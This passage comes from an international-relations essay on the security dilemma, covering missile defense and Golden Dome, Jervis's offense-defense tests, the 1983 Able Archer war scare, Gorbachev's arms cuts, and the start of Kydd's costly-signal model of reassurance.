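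Forty-four interceptors are too few to explain why Russia built weapons like these. Fear of a larger American shield could explain it, because the ABM Treaty had capped the shield's growth and nothing did after the US withdrawal. Engineers who started work in 2002 were designing for the 2020s and beyond. Alternatively, Russia's leaders may have wanted impressive new weapons anyway and used the withdrawal as a convenient reason. Soviet designers were already working on gliders in the 1980s to get past Reagan's planned shield, which fits the first explanation a little better but does not rule out the second.

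A smaller dispute was about a launcher. In 2016 the United States opened a base in Romania for interceptors aimed at Iranian missiles. The base used a launcher that American warships also use for Tomahawk cruise missiles, and Russia said the base could attack it. The United States replied that the base lacked the software and hardware to do so, but no one could confirm this from outside. Early in 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, Washington offered a way for Russia to verify that there were no Tomahawks there or at a similar base in Poland, in return for access to two Russian missile bases. Russia did not take up the offer, perhaps because it cared little about the launchers or cared more about other things.

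### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a missile shield for the whole country, later named Golden Dome. For two decades American governments had said that their homeland defenses were not meant for Russia or China. Trump's order dropped this assurance and called for defense against missiles "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". It also asked for interceptors in space and ways to defeat missiles before launch.

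China and Russia jointly objected to Golden Dome in May 2025, calling it deeply destabilizing, and China's foreign ministry said that it had strong offensive implications. In August 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, told the Conference on Disarmament that the program included offensive strike capabilities despite its declared defensive character, according to RIA Novosti's *Гатилов усомнился в оборонительном характере "Золотого купола"* (2026). He pointed to the orbiting interceptors and to the plan to stop missiles before launch. Gatilov had an interest in making the program sound sinister, but Trump had ordered a capability to stop missiles before launch, and a weapon that destroys a missile on its launcher is offensive by any ordinary definition.

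The program has since become more modest, at least for now. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a September speech by Michael Guetlein, the general in charge. The first stage, due in 2028, will link existing systems to defend against attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. The second, due in 2035, will depend on technology still in development, including directed energy.

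Protecting leaders from a surprise attack is one of the less alarming uses of a missile shield, because it preserves their ability to order retaliation. Russia and China would have much less to worry about if the program stopped there, but they cannot count on that.

Golden Dome's biggest change would be putting interceptors in space. Satellites in low orbit circle the globe, so only a few are above a given launch site at any time, and the constellation would have to be vast (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests are due in 2027.

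Funding is also uncertain. The Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion for 2027 as one-time spending outside the normal budget and only $398 million within it, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Senate appropriators disliked this arrangement and in November proposed adding $9.4 billion to the normal budget instead. Guetlein had warned in August that the program was in danger without a funding agreement.

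China has also been working on space-based interceptors. In October 2026 it fired a projectile from a satellite at a missile it had launched from Earth, according to Reuters (*China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). It is unclear whether the projectile hit. Two of Reuters' sources said US officials also see the technology as a threat to American satellites (Trevithick, *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*, 2026). The Pentagon, which is funding its own interceptors, responded that China was developing weapons that threaten American interests.

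Both governments are right about what the other's weapon can do. Of the two, Russia has criticized only the United States. On December 1, Trump said the United States was already testing weapons in space. Three days later, Russia's foreign ministry said American steps in space were bringing the world closer to a point of no return, according to Vesti.ru's *Захарова назвала деструктивными испытания оружия США в космосе* (2026).

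Outsiders barely detected the Chinese test, so they had little chance to judge whether the weapon looked defensive. Chinese state media had described the satellite, Shiyan-33, as a platform for experiments on the space environment. Novelly (2026), in *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*, reports that trackers went back over their data after the news broke. One tracking company, LeoLabs, found only "minor indications" of odd behavior on two dates and could not link them to a weapon.

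### Telling a shield from a sword

Diplomats argued long before the missile age about whether observers can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, the Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that some weapons were clearly one or the other, even if no sharp line separated the two kinds. Jervis sided with Simon and asked whether each weapon is more useful for keeping an enemy out of your territory or for getting into his.

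Jervis's clearest test is mobility. An army cannot invade with a fort, a land mine, or a railway built to a gauge that foreign trains cannot use. He also considered range. Short-range fighters can cover an advancing army, but they cannot reach far into a neighbor's country. Another test is whether a weapon is good at destroying fixed positions. France in 1940 would have needed no tanks if Germany had had none, while Germany needed them either way because they were its only chance of breaking through the French lines. Weapons that depend on surprise are also nearly always offensive.

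The tests give quite different results for two kinds of missile defense.

| Jervis's test | Interceptors in silos guarding one missile field | Interceptors in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | None | They circle the Earth constantly |
| Range | Missiles heading for that region | Missiles rising from any country they pass over |
| Use against fixed positions | None | None against the ground, but satellites on predictable orbits are easy targets |
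| Value of surprise | Little | High, if the target is a satellite |

For nuclear weapons, though, Jervis thought that what a system protects matters most. Hardened silos and warning systems are purely defensive because they do not make a first strike easier. City defenses are mainly offensive because a state whose people are safe from retaliation can threaten others freely. He saw the same problem at sea, where missile submarines serve retaliation and the forces that hunt them are the threat.

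A single weapon reveals little about its owner's plans. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem harmless. Forts can also help an aggressor. Jervis notes that in 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France could not come to their aid.

An observer can sometimes interpret a state's whole military posture, especially the capabilities it lacks. A country with strong forts, fixed guns and a small army cannot do much harm to its neighbors, whatever its intentions. If a state builds a missile shield, observers can check whether it also has missiles accurate enough to destroy silos and forces able to track submarines. A state that wanted its shield to look defensive could do without some of these, and Jervis suggested that the United States might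 give up some of its ability to hunt Soviet submarines for this reason.

This method has limits, because peaceful states sometimes want offensive arms. Jervis mentions states that have allies to rescue, as in 1914, states that must retake lost territory, and states for which pure defense costs too much. The last reason applies to Golden Dome. Destroying a missile on its launcher is cheaper than hitting its warheads in flight, so even a government that cared only about protecting its people would be tempted to attack missiles before launch.

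The ABM Treaty avoided much of the difficulty by limiting the number and location of defenses and the direction radars could face, all of which satellites could photograph. Its negotiators therefore did not have to settle whether an interceptor is offensive or defensive. The treaty also kept each side's defenses well short of a shield that would have mattered. Since large radars take years to build, each side would have had plenty of warning if the other had begun building such a shield.

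### Can anyone measure the balance?

Many scholars doubt that concepts like these can explain much. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, lists the common criticisms that no one can classify weapons as offensive or defensive, that states misjudge whether offense or defense has the advantage, and that they shape the advantage to suit their plans.

John Mearsheimer argued in *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) that most weapons are useful for both attack and defense, and that a strategy that promises a quick win is what tempts a state to attack. In 1940 France and its allies had at least as many tanks as Germany but lost because of how the two sides used them.

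In a 2000 article, Keir Lieber challenged the common rule that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. He argued that railways, the great advance in mobility of the nineteenth century, mostly helped defenders, who could rush troops along their own lines while invaders had to walk once they passed the end of theirs. He also found little evidence that leaders' beliefs about technology had decided whether they went to war.

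Stephen Biddle raises the most damaging objection to judging a rival by its equipment. He argues that how an army fights matters more than what it owns. In March 1918 the Germans attacked the British with much the same weapons that had produced three years of stalemate, and advanced about 40 miles in two weeks. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with heavy bombers and more than a thousand tanks, and stalled within days against a deep defense. Biddle accepts that there is a balance between attack and defense, but argues that technology is a poor guide to it.

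Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann replied to the earlier critics in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998). They define the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. If a defender spends $10 billion and an attacker would need $30 billion to beat it, the ratio is 3. This definition removes the need to classify weapons as offensive or defensive. If both sides acquire tanks and the attacker then needs only $20 billion, the ratio falls to 2, so tanks have helped the offense even though both armies use them for both purposes. The ratio applies to a particular pair of states and their geography, and it assumes that each side fights as well as it can. Glaser and Kaufmann point out that military staffs already make such estimates when they plan campaigns.

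Glaser and Kaufmann's reply deals with Mearsheimer's point about dual-purpose weapons but is less successful against Biddle. By assuming that both sides fight as well as they can, they leave out much of what decided the battles of 1918 and 1944, and critics whom Lynn-Jones cites say that they confuse the balance with power and skill. The assumption also means that the ratio can differ from what leaders believe it to be, as it would have before 1914.

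Missile defense should be the easiest case for their method, since skill matters less than physics and cost, and Nitze's test was essentially their ratio. Even here, cost estimates differ widely. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying out Trump's order in full would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Guetlein's figure for his program is $185 billion over ten. The two estimates cover different systems. The Pentagon refused to brief the budget office on its plans, and Russian and Chinese analysts have even less information.

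The method can therefore identify large differences, such as whether a decoy costs less than the interceptor it wastes, but not small ones. Lynn-Jones is probably right that scholars should work with separate balances for particular regions and pairs of states instead of looking for one that holds everywhere. The ratio also doesn't make offensive and defensive preparations easier to tell apart. A government may know that attacking costs three times as much as defending and still not know why its neighbor is buying tanks.

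## The Able Archer exercise of 1983

In November 1983 NATO headquarters in Western Europe rehearsed the start of a nuclear war, and parts of the Soviet air force went on alert. No Western government was planning an attack. Studies of the security dilemma often cite the episode as a near disaster, but historians disagree about whether anyone in Moscow expected a real strike.

Relations were already bad. In the spring of 1983, 40 American warships had simulated all-out war with the Soviet Union in the Pacific. According to the National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, Navy aircraft flew a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site on Zeleny, a small island in the Kurils. Moscow protested, and the State Department rejected the protest because it did not regard the island as Soviet. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean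 airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. The United States was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, believed they could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes.

### What NATO rehearsed

Able Archer was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters send each other messages and hardly any troops move. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a months-long series of maneuvers that, by the Soviet defense minister's count, involved 300,000 people from Norway to Turkey. In the script, wars between Soviet and American clients in the Middle East spread to Europe, and on November 4 the Soviet army invaded West Germany under cover of chemical weapons. NATO responded with nuclear strikes on East European cities, then launched an all-out attack when the invasion continued. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*,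 the historian Simon Miles dates the exercise to November 7 to 11, though some records put its start several days earlier.

NATO held Able Archer every year but changed it in 1983. In a March 1984 report, republished by the National Security Archive (2025), British officials wrote that NATO had substantially altered its procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war. Earlier exercises had begun with forces already at General Alert, the highest level, while the 1983 exercise simulated moving them there step by step from normal readiness. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the United States had also flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence during Autumn Forge, and that some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

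These changes made the rehearsal more realistic, which made it more useful to NATO but also harder for a Soviet listener to distinguish from the real thing.

### Operation RYAN

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981 in an effort called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that their main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. In February 1983 headquarters sent stations in the West a list of 20 tasks. Officers were to find out where government leaders would go in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. The directive warned that an attack would probably come "under the guise of maneuvers, training, etc."

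Many of these signs were poor evidence. One East German list included unusually full parking lots at government buildings. Suppose a lot is full at night in nine out of ten weeks before a war and in three out of ten ordinary weeks. Seeing a full lot then triples the odds of war, for example from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. During a realistic exercise the lot is nearly as likely to be full as before an attack, so a full lot hardly helps an observer tell the two apart.

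KGB headquarters also required its stations to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, never thought an attack was coming, but later said that some of his station's reports might have fed the alarm in Moscow.

Miles argues that RYAN was too immature to have caused a crisis. It was mainly a research project to build a computer system that could weigh the signs, and the Soviet bloc's intelligence services did not agree on the final list of 292 signs until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, thought it a "burdensome waste of time". This is a good reason to doubt that a RYAN report could have set off a Soviet attack, but a weaker reason to doubt that the men who ordered the project were afraid.

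### The Soviet alert

The fullest account of the Soviet military reaction comes from a January 1989 memo by Leonard Perroots, who was the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode reproduced the memo in 2021. On the evening of November 2, the Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and have it ready within 30 minutes, for a total of at least 108 aircraft. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming pods because of an unexpected weight problem, and Perroots's analysts inferred that it was loading weapons it had never carried before. A month later, American eavesdroppers reported that the Soviet 4th Air Army, in Poland, had joined the alert, and that its measures "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

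According to Jones and colleagues, the Soviets stopped nearly all military flights except intelligence missions from November 4 to 10, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. Viktor Yesin, an officer in the Soviet missile forces, later recalled that his own and other nuclear units went on combat alert and received news of the exercise every six or eight hours.

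Perroots read the first report on November 5. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces, and Perroots advised him to wait because the evidence was too thin. If Minter had raised it, Soviet observers would have seen the Americans arm real aircraft during an exercise that already simulated this. Perroots later wrote that if he had known how extensive the Soviet alert was, he was not sure what he would have advised. Better intelligence about the Soviet aircraft might therefore have made things worse, unless it also explained why the Soviets were arming them.

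### How the fear reached Washington

Gordievsky told his British handlers about the mood at KGB headquarters, and the British told the Americans. The British ambassador, Oliver Wright, raised the danger with Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official, whose staff responded skeptically. Some Americans suspected that the British were using the story to get Reagan to soften his rhetoric and delay the missiles. In May 1984 the US intelligence agencies said in a joint estimate that they strongly believed Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, but conceded that they had been unable to examine in detail how the Soviets had interpreted recent NATO exercises.

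On November 18, 1983, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them, without being soft on them. He then asked what they had that anyone would want. In another note, which the National Security Archive has also published, he wrote that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and that he wanted to explore this with them face to face. In June 1984 William Casey, the CIA director, sent him a memo listing unusual Soviet military moves, and Reagan called the moves "really scary".

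In a televised speech on January 16, 1984, Reagan called for dialogue and deep cuts in nuclear weapons, and said that the two countries' foremost common interest was to avoid war. He also rejected the view that the danger of conflict was growing, arguing that a stronger America made Soviet leaders less likely to doubt its resolve. That argument belongs to the deterrence model. It would have worried a Soviet leader who feared American strength, though the rest of the speech was more reassuring.

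It is unclear how much the scare influenced the speech. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said in 1988 that it had no influence, because Reagan had always planned to rearm first and negotiate later. Reagan's diary suggests that Soviet fear was at least on his mind two months before the speech. He could have planned to negotiate all along and still have had a new reason to do it. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, adds that Reagan's belief in a war scare, correct or not, helped push him toward a steadier relationship with Moscow.

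### Did Moscow expect an attack?

Perroots sent his 1989 memo to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, which then investigated. Its report, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews, all with American or British officials. The board had little doubt that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that some Soviet forces had been preparing to preempt or answer a NATO strike. It concluded that Washington might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" that year, but admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to judge. The government declassified the report in 2015.

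Miles found much less alarm in the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies. East German officers knew the outline of the script in advance and told their superiors that the nuclear part did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. Czechoslovak military intelligence devoted little more than a page to the exercise. East Germany also had a spy at NATO headquarters in Brussels, who saw no preparations for war, and Soviet listeners monitored the circuits that would have carried a real order to fire. The Soviet alert ended on November 9, which by Miles's account was the day the script turned to nuclear weapons. A government that expected the exercise to hide a nuclear attack would be unlikely to end its alert that day.

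In *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, Miles (2021) adds an argument from the 1984 estimate, that Moscow would have alerted far more than a few air units if it had thought NATO might attack. The board's answer to that argument was that the estimators never specified which precautions they would expect a frightened Soviet Union to take, so they had no standard for judging these too few.

Both camps quote some of the same witnesses. Miles cites Yesin as saying that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and not planning a real strike. In the interview published by the National Security Archive, Yesin continues, "although of course we couldn't fully eliminate the chance". Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that the leaders he served did not expect a sudden American attack, but named Andropov as the probable exception. Andropov told the East German security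 minister in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one, and added that he might be wrong.

The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, spent its first two meetings after the exercise mostly on domestic matters. This is only limited evidence that Soviet leaders were not alarmed, because Andropov was gravely ill in November 1983 and governing from a hospital bed. Still, his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits, and the Politburo had met at once after Soviet forces shot down the airliner.

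The documents released since 2015 have strengthened both sides of the argument. The Soviet papers that the National Security Archive published in 2018 confirm that Andropov gave the speech Gordievsky had described. They also include a confidential General Staff article that repeated the defense minister's public complaint that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment. The Perroots memo shows a more serious alert than the public had known about. A CIA report that the Archive obtained and published in 2025 describes a Soviet doctrine with "a strong bias for preemption" and notes that the Pershing II gave Moscow another reason to fire first if it thought NATO was about to. But the CIA's analysts also wrote that they did not know how much of the scare was real fear and how much Soviet officials had created or exploited. The State Department removed the pages containing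 the Perroots memo from its official history after the courts let the CIA withhold the original.

None of these papers shows that any Soviet leader expected an attack that week, and Miles is probably right that none did. There is much better evidence that they feared a longer-term threat. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, wrote in January 1984 that Soviet leaders were not overly nervous about an immediate clash but were very nervous about the military balance five to ten years ahead. That would explain why their officers took precautions against an exercise they knew was routine.

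### Why Washington had not asked

McFarlane recalled that Reagan saw two possible explanations for the reports of Soviet fear. Either the Soviets were "paranoid in strange ways", which the United States could not let bother it, or they were faking fear to intimidate the United States, which was even more reason to ignore them. Both explanations leave out the possibility that American conduct had given the Soviets good reason to be afraid. Reagan also overlooked this possibility in his diary, where he wanted to calm the Soviets but could not imagine why anyone would attack them.

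The board called it an "especially grave" error to assume that because Americans know they will not start a world war, the Kremlin's next leaders will believe it too. Spirals start with this kind of false belief about what a rival believes. American officials were so sure of their own intentions that they hardly asked whether Moscow shared their certainty, and the reassuring estimates of 1984 gave them no reason to reexamine their own exercises.

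The National Security Council had kept Reagan, Vice President George Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of Able Archer to show that it was only a rehearsal, while people elsewhere in the government were trying to frighten the Soviets. An official history by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, says of the earlier naval and air probes along Soviet borders that "these actions were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". Officials who knew about Able Archer but not about those operations had little chance of guessing how the exercise would look to Moscow.

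Booth and Wheeler call the missing habit "security dilemma sensibility". They define it as the intention and ability to see that a rival's military moves may have complicated motives, including fear, and that one's own actions may have provoked that fear. An official who has it can still consider whether a rival is frightened and decide that it is not. Van Jackson, a former Pentagon strategist, proposes a way to make this routine in Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*. He would have American officials ask how each new base, arms sale or exercise makes the United States safer and how it affects China's view of American intentions. When China does something they dislike, they should ask how much it is responding to American actions.

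Soon after Able Archer, some officials were already suggesting precautions that required no trust in Soviet goodwill. Perroots proposed moving the exercise away from November 7, a Soviet holiday when a lack of Soviet flying always looked innocent. Colin Powell, then an aide to the defense secretary, warned in a memo about a 1984 exercise that a worldwide nuclear rehearsal might look like an intention to use the weapons.

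### When fear is a bargaining tactic

If a government takes its rival's fears seriously, the rival has a reason to exaggerate them. In 1983 the Soviet Union was campaigning to stop the Pershing deployment, and talk of imminent war brought West European protesters into the streets. Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov, a senior foreign policy aide in the Kremlin, later admitted that "we scared our own people". *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study by the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer, also found that the Kremlin exploited the scare at home.

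The board proposed a way to act without settling the question. Analysts would list each plausible explanation, estimate its probability, and estimate the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose that ignoring a real fear would do 100 units of harm, and that the right response would remove the danger. If the fear is fake, the government loses the C units it put into the response. Responding is then worthwhile if the probability that the fear is real exceeds C / (C + 100).

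| Response | Cost if the fear is fake | Worthwhile if the chance of real fear exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Send a private message explaining the exercise | 1 | 1% |
| Make the exercise less realistic | 5 | 5% |
| Cancel a missile deployment | 50 | 33% |

The costs are invented, but they show why a skeptic in 1984 could have supported the first two steps and still rejected the third, which Moscow was demanding. Reagan reasoned similarly in his diary entry, where he insisted on reassuring the Soviets without going soft.

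Analysts can also check whether a rival expresses fear in secret. Soviet speeches about the danger of war were aimed partly at Western voters, so they are weak evidence of real fear. The RYAN directive went to each station chief by name, in a file marked strictly personal, and a bluff meant for the West would not have needed a secret order. Secrecy does not rule out a domestic motive, however. Gordievsky suspected that RYAN might be a ploy in Kremlin politics, and two US intelligence officials thought Andropov might have exaggerated the American threat to win the army's support for his rise to power.

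The air force alert is harder to interpret. Some American analysts thought the Soviets wanted the United States to notice moves like this one and become more conciliatory. If so, the plan went badly, because the Americans took about a week to notice that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying.

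## Gorbachev's arms cuts, 1987–1990

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union campaigned unsuccessfully to keep American Pershing II missiles out of West Germany. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985, got rid of them in 1987 by agreeing to give up more than twice as many missiles of his own. Over the next three years he cut his army, pulled tanks out of Eastern Europe and let the Communist governments there fall. Political scientists treat this as the leading case of reassurance, or action meant to convince a rival that one does not intend to attack or exploit it. They disagree about how much the reassurance achieved, since the Soviet Union was also running out of money.

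### What Gorbachev gave up

| Date | Step | Size |
|---|---|---|
| December 1987 | Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | 1,846 Soviet missiles, against 846 American ones |
| May 1988 to February 1989 | Withdrawal from Afghanistan | About 100,000 troops |
| December 1988 | Promise of unilateral cuts, made at the United Nations | 500,000 troops out of about 5.1 million; 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft from Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union |
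| 1989 | No use of force to save allied governments | Communist rule in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania |
| July 1990 | Consent to a united Germany in NATO | East Germany, where the Soviet army had more than 300,000 troops |

Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on December 8, 1987. It abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. To get it, Gorbachev dropped his demands that the treaty count British and French missiles and that Reagan limit his missile shield. He let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases, which earlier Soviet leaders had refused to do. He also scrapped the SS-23, although Soviet officers put its range at only 400 kilometers.

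Gorbachev next wanted a treaty on long-range missiles, but by the summer of 1988 it was clear that Reagan would leave office first. According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev's advisers were considering troop cuts that both alliances would make together. In late October he decided to cut alone. He told aides that the speech announcing it should be "Fulton in reverse", after the Missouri town where Winston Churchill had warned of an iron curtain in 1946. He was nervous about his generals and never gave the full Politburo the numbers. He also did not want to publish Soviet arms spending, which he put at over twice the American figure. If that came out, he told the Politburo, "all our new thinking and our new foreign policy will go to hell."

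On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that six tank divisions, 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Units trained to land troops and cross rivers under fire, which a defending army has little need for, would leave with them. The remaining divisions would take on a structure that Gorbachev (1988), in *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*, called "unambiguously defensive". These changes were an attempt to pass the test Jervis had proposed ten years earlier, which asks whether a force is more useful for keeping an enemy out or for entering his territory.

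The cuts removed a much larger share of tank divisions than of troops. The six divisions made up more than 40 percent of the Soviet tank divisions in the region, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, while the 50,000 troops were only about 10 percent of the soldiers. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance, would still have far more tanks and artillery than NATO. William Waldegrave, a British minister, said in a written answer to Parliament that its advantage would fall from about 3 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1 (Hansard, 1988).

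In October 1989 the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* estimated that up to 2,800 Soviet tanks had left Eastern Europe, about half the number Gorbachev had promised to withdraw. Some of what American analysts saw did not match what Soviet officials had told the West. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had said in January that the army would destroy all the tanks it withdrew from Eastern Europe, but it was moving them to units and depots in the Soviet Union. It was also leaving most of the departing divisions' artillery with the divisions that stayed, whose artillery battalions were growing from 18 guns to 24.

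The analysts still judged the withdrawal real. The remaining force would be best suited to defense and could attack only on a small scale, because a deep offensive against NATO would first require "a massive and lengthy mobilization". But the Soviets were not obliged to complete the withdrawal and could change the plan as they carried it out.

### The pause of 1989

After the speech Gorbachev met Reagan and George H. W. Bush, the president-elect, on Governors Island in New York harbor. He hoped for an American initiative to match his own. Reagan said it all sounded good to him, and Bush said he "would need a little time to review the issues".

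The speech had caught Washington unprepared. Two weeks earlier, a US intelligence estimate had concluded that the Soviets preferred to trade cuts with NATO and might present a reorganization as a reduction. Douglas MacEachin, the CIA's chief Soviet analyst, was testifying to a Senate committee while Gorbachev spoke, and he dismissed talk of very large cuts as unfounded. After the news came in, he said that if his analysts had forecast a cut of 500,000 the week before, "we would have been told we were crazy". They had struggled to get anyone to consider a cut of 50,000 or 60,000.

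The new administration ordered a policy review that took months, and Bush did not meet Gorbachev again until December 1989, at Malta. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had argued against an early summit because he thought that, without an arms agreement to sign, it would produce only good feelings, which Gorbachev would use to weaken the West's resolve. Scowcroft later wrote that Soviet leaders were "masters at creating these enervating atmospheres". Some allies had similar worries. While Gorbachev was in New York, Italy's defense minister complained to the American envoy Paul Nitze that it was hard to maintain support for defense spending because parliaments were becoming "infected with the sense of diminished threat".

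US intelligence analysts were split as well. Some thought Moscow wanted a breathing space and would return to its old ways once its economy recovered. Others saw a lasting change in how Soviet leaders understood their interests. Both theories predicted much the same behavior at the end of 1988.

The National Security Archive, which has published the Soviet planning documents, holds that the optimists were right and that the pause lost at least a year of arms reductions. This is a little harsh on the skeptics, who did not have those documents and were judging promises that would take two years to carry out. But they underestimated the harm in waiting. By the Malta summit, Gorbachev was losing his ability to deliver what he had offered, and Bush could have met him months earlier without giving up any weapons.

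### When Western leaders changed their minds

No single step convinced everyone. Reagan had changed his view the most by mid-1988, after the INF Treaty and the start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. When a reporter in Moscow asked him that spring whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire, he said no, he had been talking about another time and another era. In November 1988, three weeks before Gorbachev's speech at the United Nations, British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher said the Cold War was over.

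Bush's advisers wanted more from Gorbachev. In May 1989 Bush said in Texas that a new relationship had to be earned, and his list of conditions included self-determination for Eastern Europe. Events there soon tested whether the Soviet Union would allow it. Poland's Communists lost an election in June, and by late August a Catholic newspaper editor was prime minister. Hungary opened its border to fleeing East Germans in September, and the Berlin Wall fell on November 9. The Soviet Union had sent tanks to crush lesser challenges in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but in 1989 it kept them in their barracks.

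Bush visited Poland and Hungary in July 1989 and decided on the way home to propose the meeting with Gorbachev that was later held at Malta. His secretary of state, James Baker, later dated the end of the Cold War to August 3, 1990, when he and the Soviet foreign minister jointly condemned the invasion of Kuwait by Iraq, a Soviet client. The most skeptical officials in Washington were thus the last to change their minds, and they did so mostly because of what Gorbachev allowed to happen in Eastern Europe.

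### Kydd's model of reassurance

A costly signal is an action that reveals a state's intentions because a state with hostile aims would lose too much by taking it. Andrew Kydd built a theory of reassurance on this idea and applied it to Gorbachev. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are. Kydd developed the theory further in his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*.

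Two states play two rounds. In each round both choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and the first round is worth α times as much as the second. Each state knows its own type but not its rival's. Trust, written *t*, is the probability it gives to the rival being a security seeker. These payoffs fit the two types:

| Outcome of a round | Security-seeking state | Expansionist state |
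|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| It defects, the rival cooperates | 2 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| It cooperates, the rival defects | 0 | 0 |

A betrayal hurts both types equally, but only the expansionist does better by betraying a cooperative rival than by cooperating with it.

The second round is the last, so neither side has a reputation to protect. An expansionist defects, because that always earns it 1 more than cooperating. A security seeker that assigns probability *p* to its rival being one too expects 3*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from defecting, so it cooperates only if *p* is at least one half. If *t* is below one half and they learn nothing from the first round, two security seekers will both defect, although each would prefer that both cooperate.

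If security seekers cooperate and expansionists defect in the first round, each state learns which type the other is, and two security seekers can safely cooperate in the second round. States will behave this way only if neither type gains by acting like the other.

An expansionist could pose as a security seeker. Cooperating in the first round would cost it 1 whatever its rival did, and since the round is weighted by α, the pose costs α. The reward comes in the second round. With probability *t* the rival is a security seeker, who now trusts the expansionist and lets it take 3 instead of 1, so the expected reward is 2*t*. The expansionist will not bother to pose if the cost is at least as large as the reward:

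α ≥ 2*t*

A security seeker has to be willing to run the risk. If its rival is a fellow security seeker, cooperating earns it 3 instead of 2, a gain of 1. If the rival is an expansionist, cooperating earns it 0 instead of 1, a loss of 1. On average cooperating costs it α(1 − *t*) − α*t*, which is α(1 − 2*t*). Its reward in the second round is also 2*t*, because with probability *t* it gets mutual cooperation, worth 3, instead of mutual defection, worth 1. It will take the risk if α(1 − 2*t*) ≤ 2*t*, which means:

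α ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*)

A first step that falls between these limits separates the types.

| Trust (*t*) | Smallest step an expansionist will not copy | Largest step a security seeker will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

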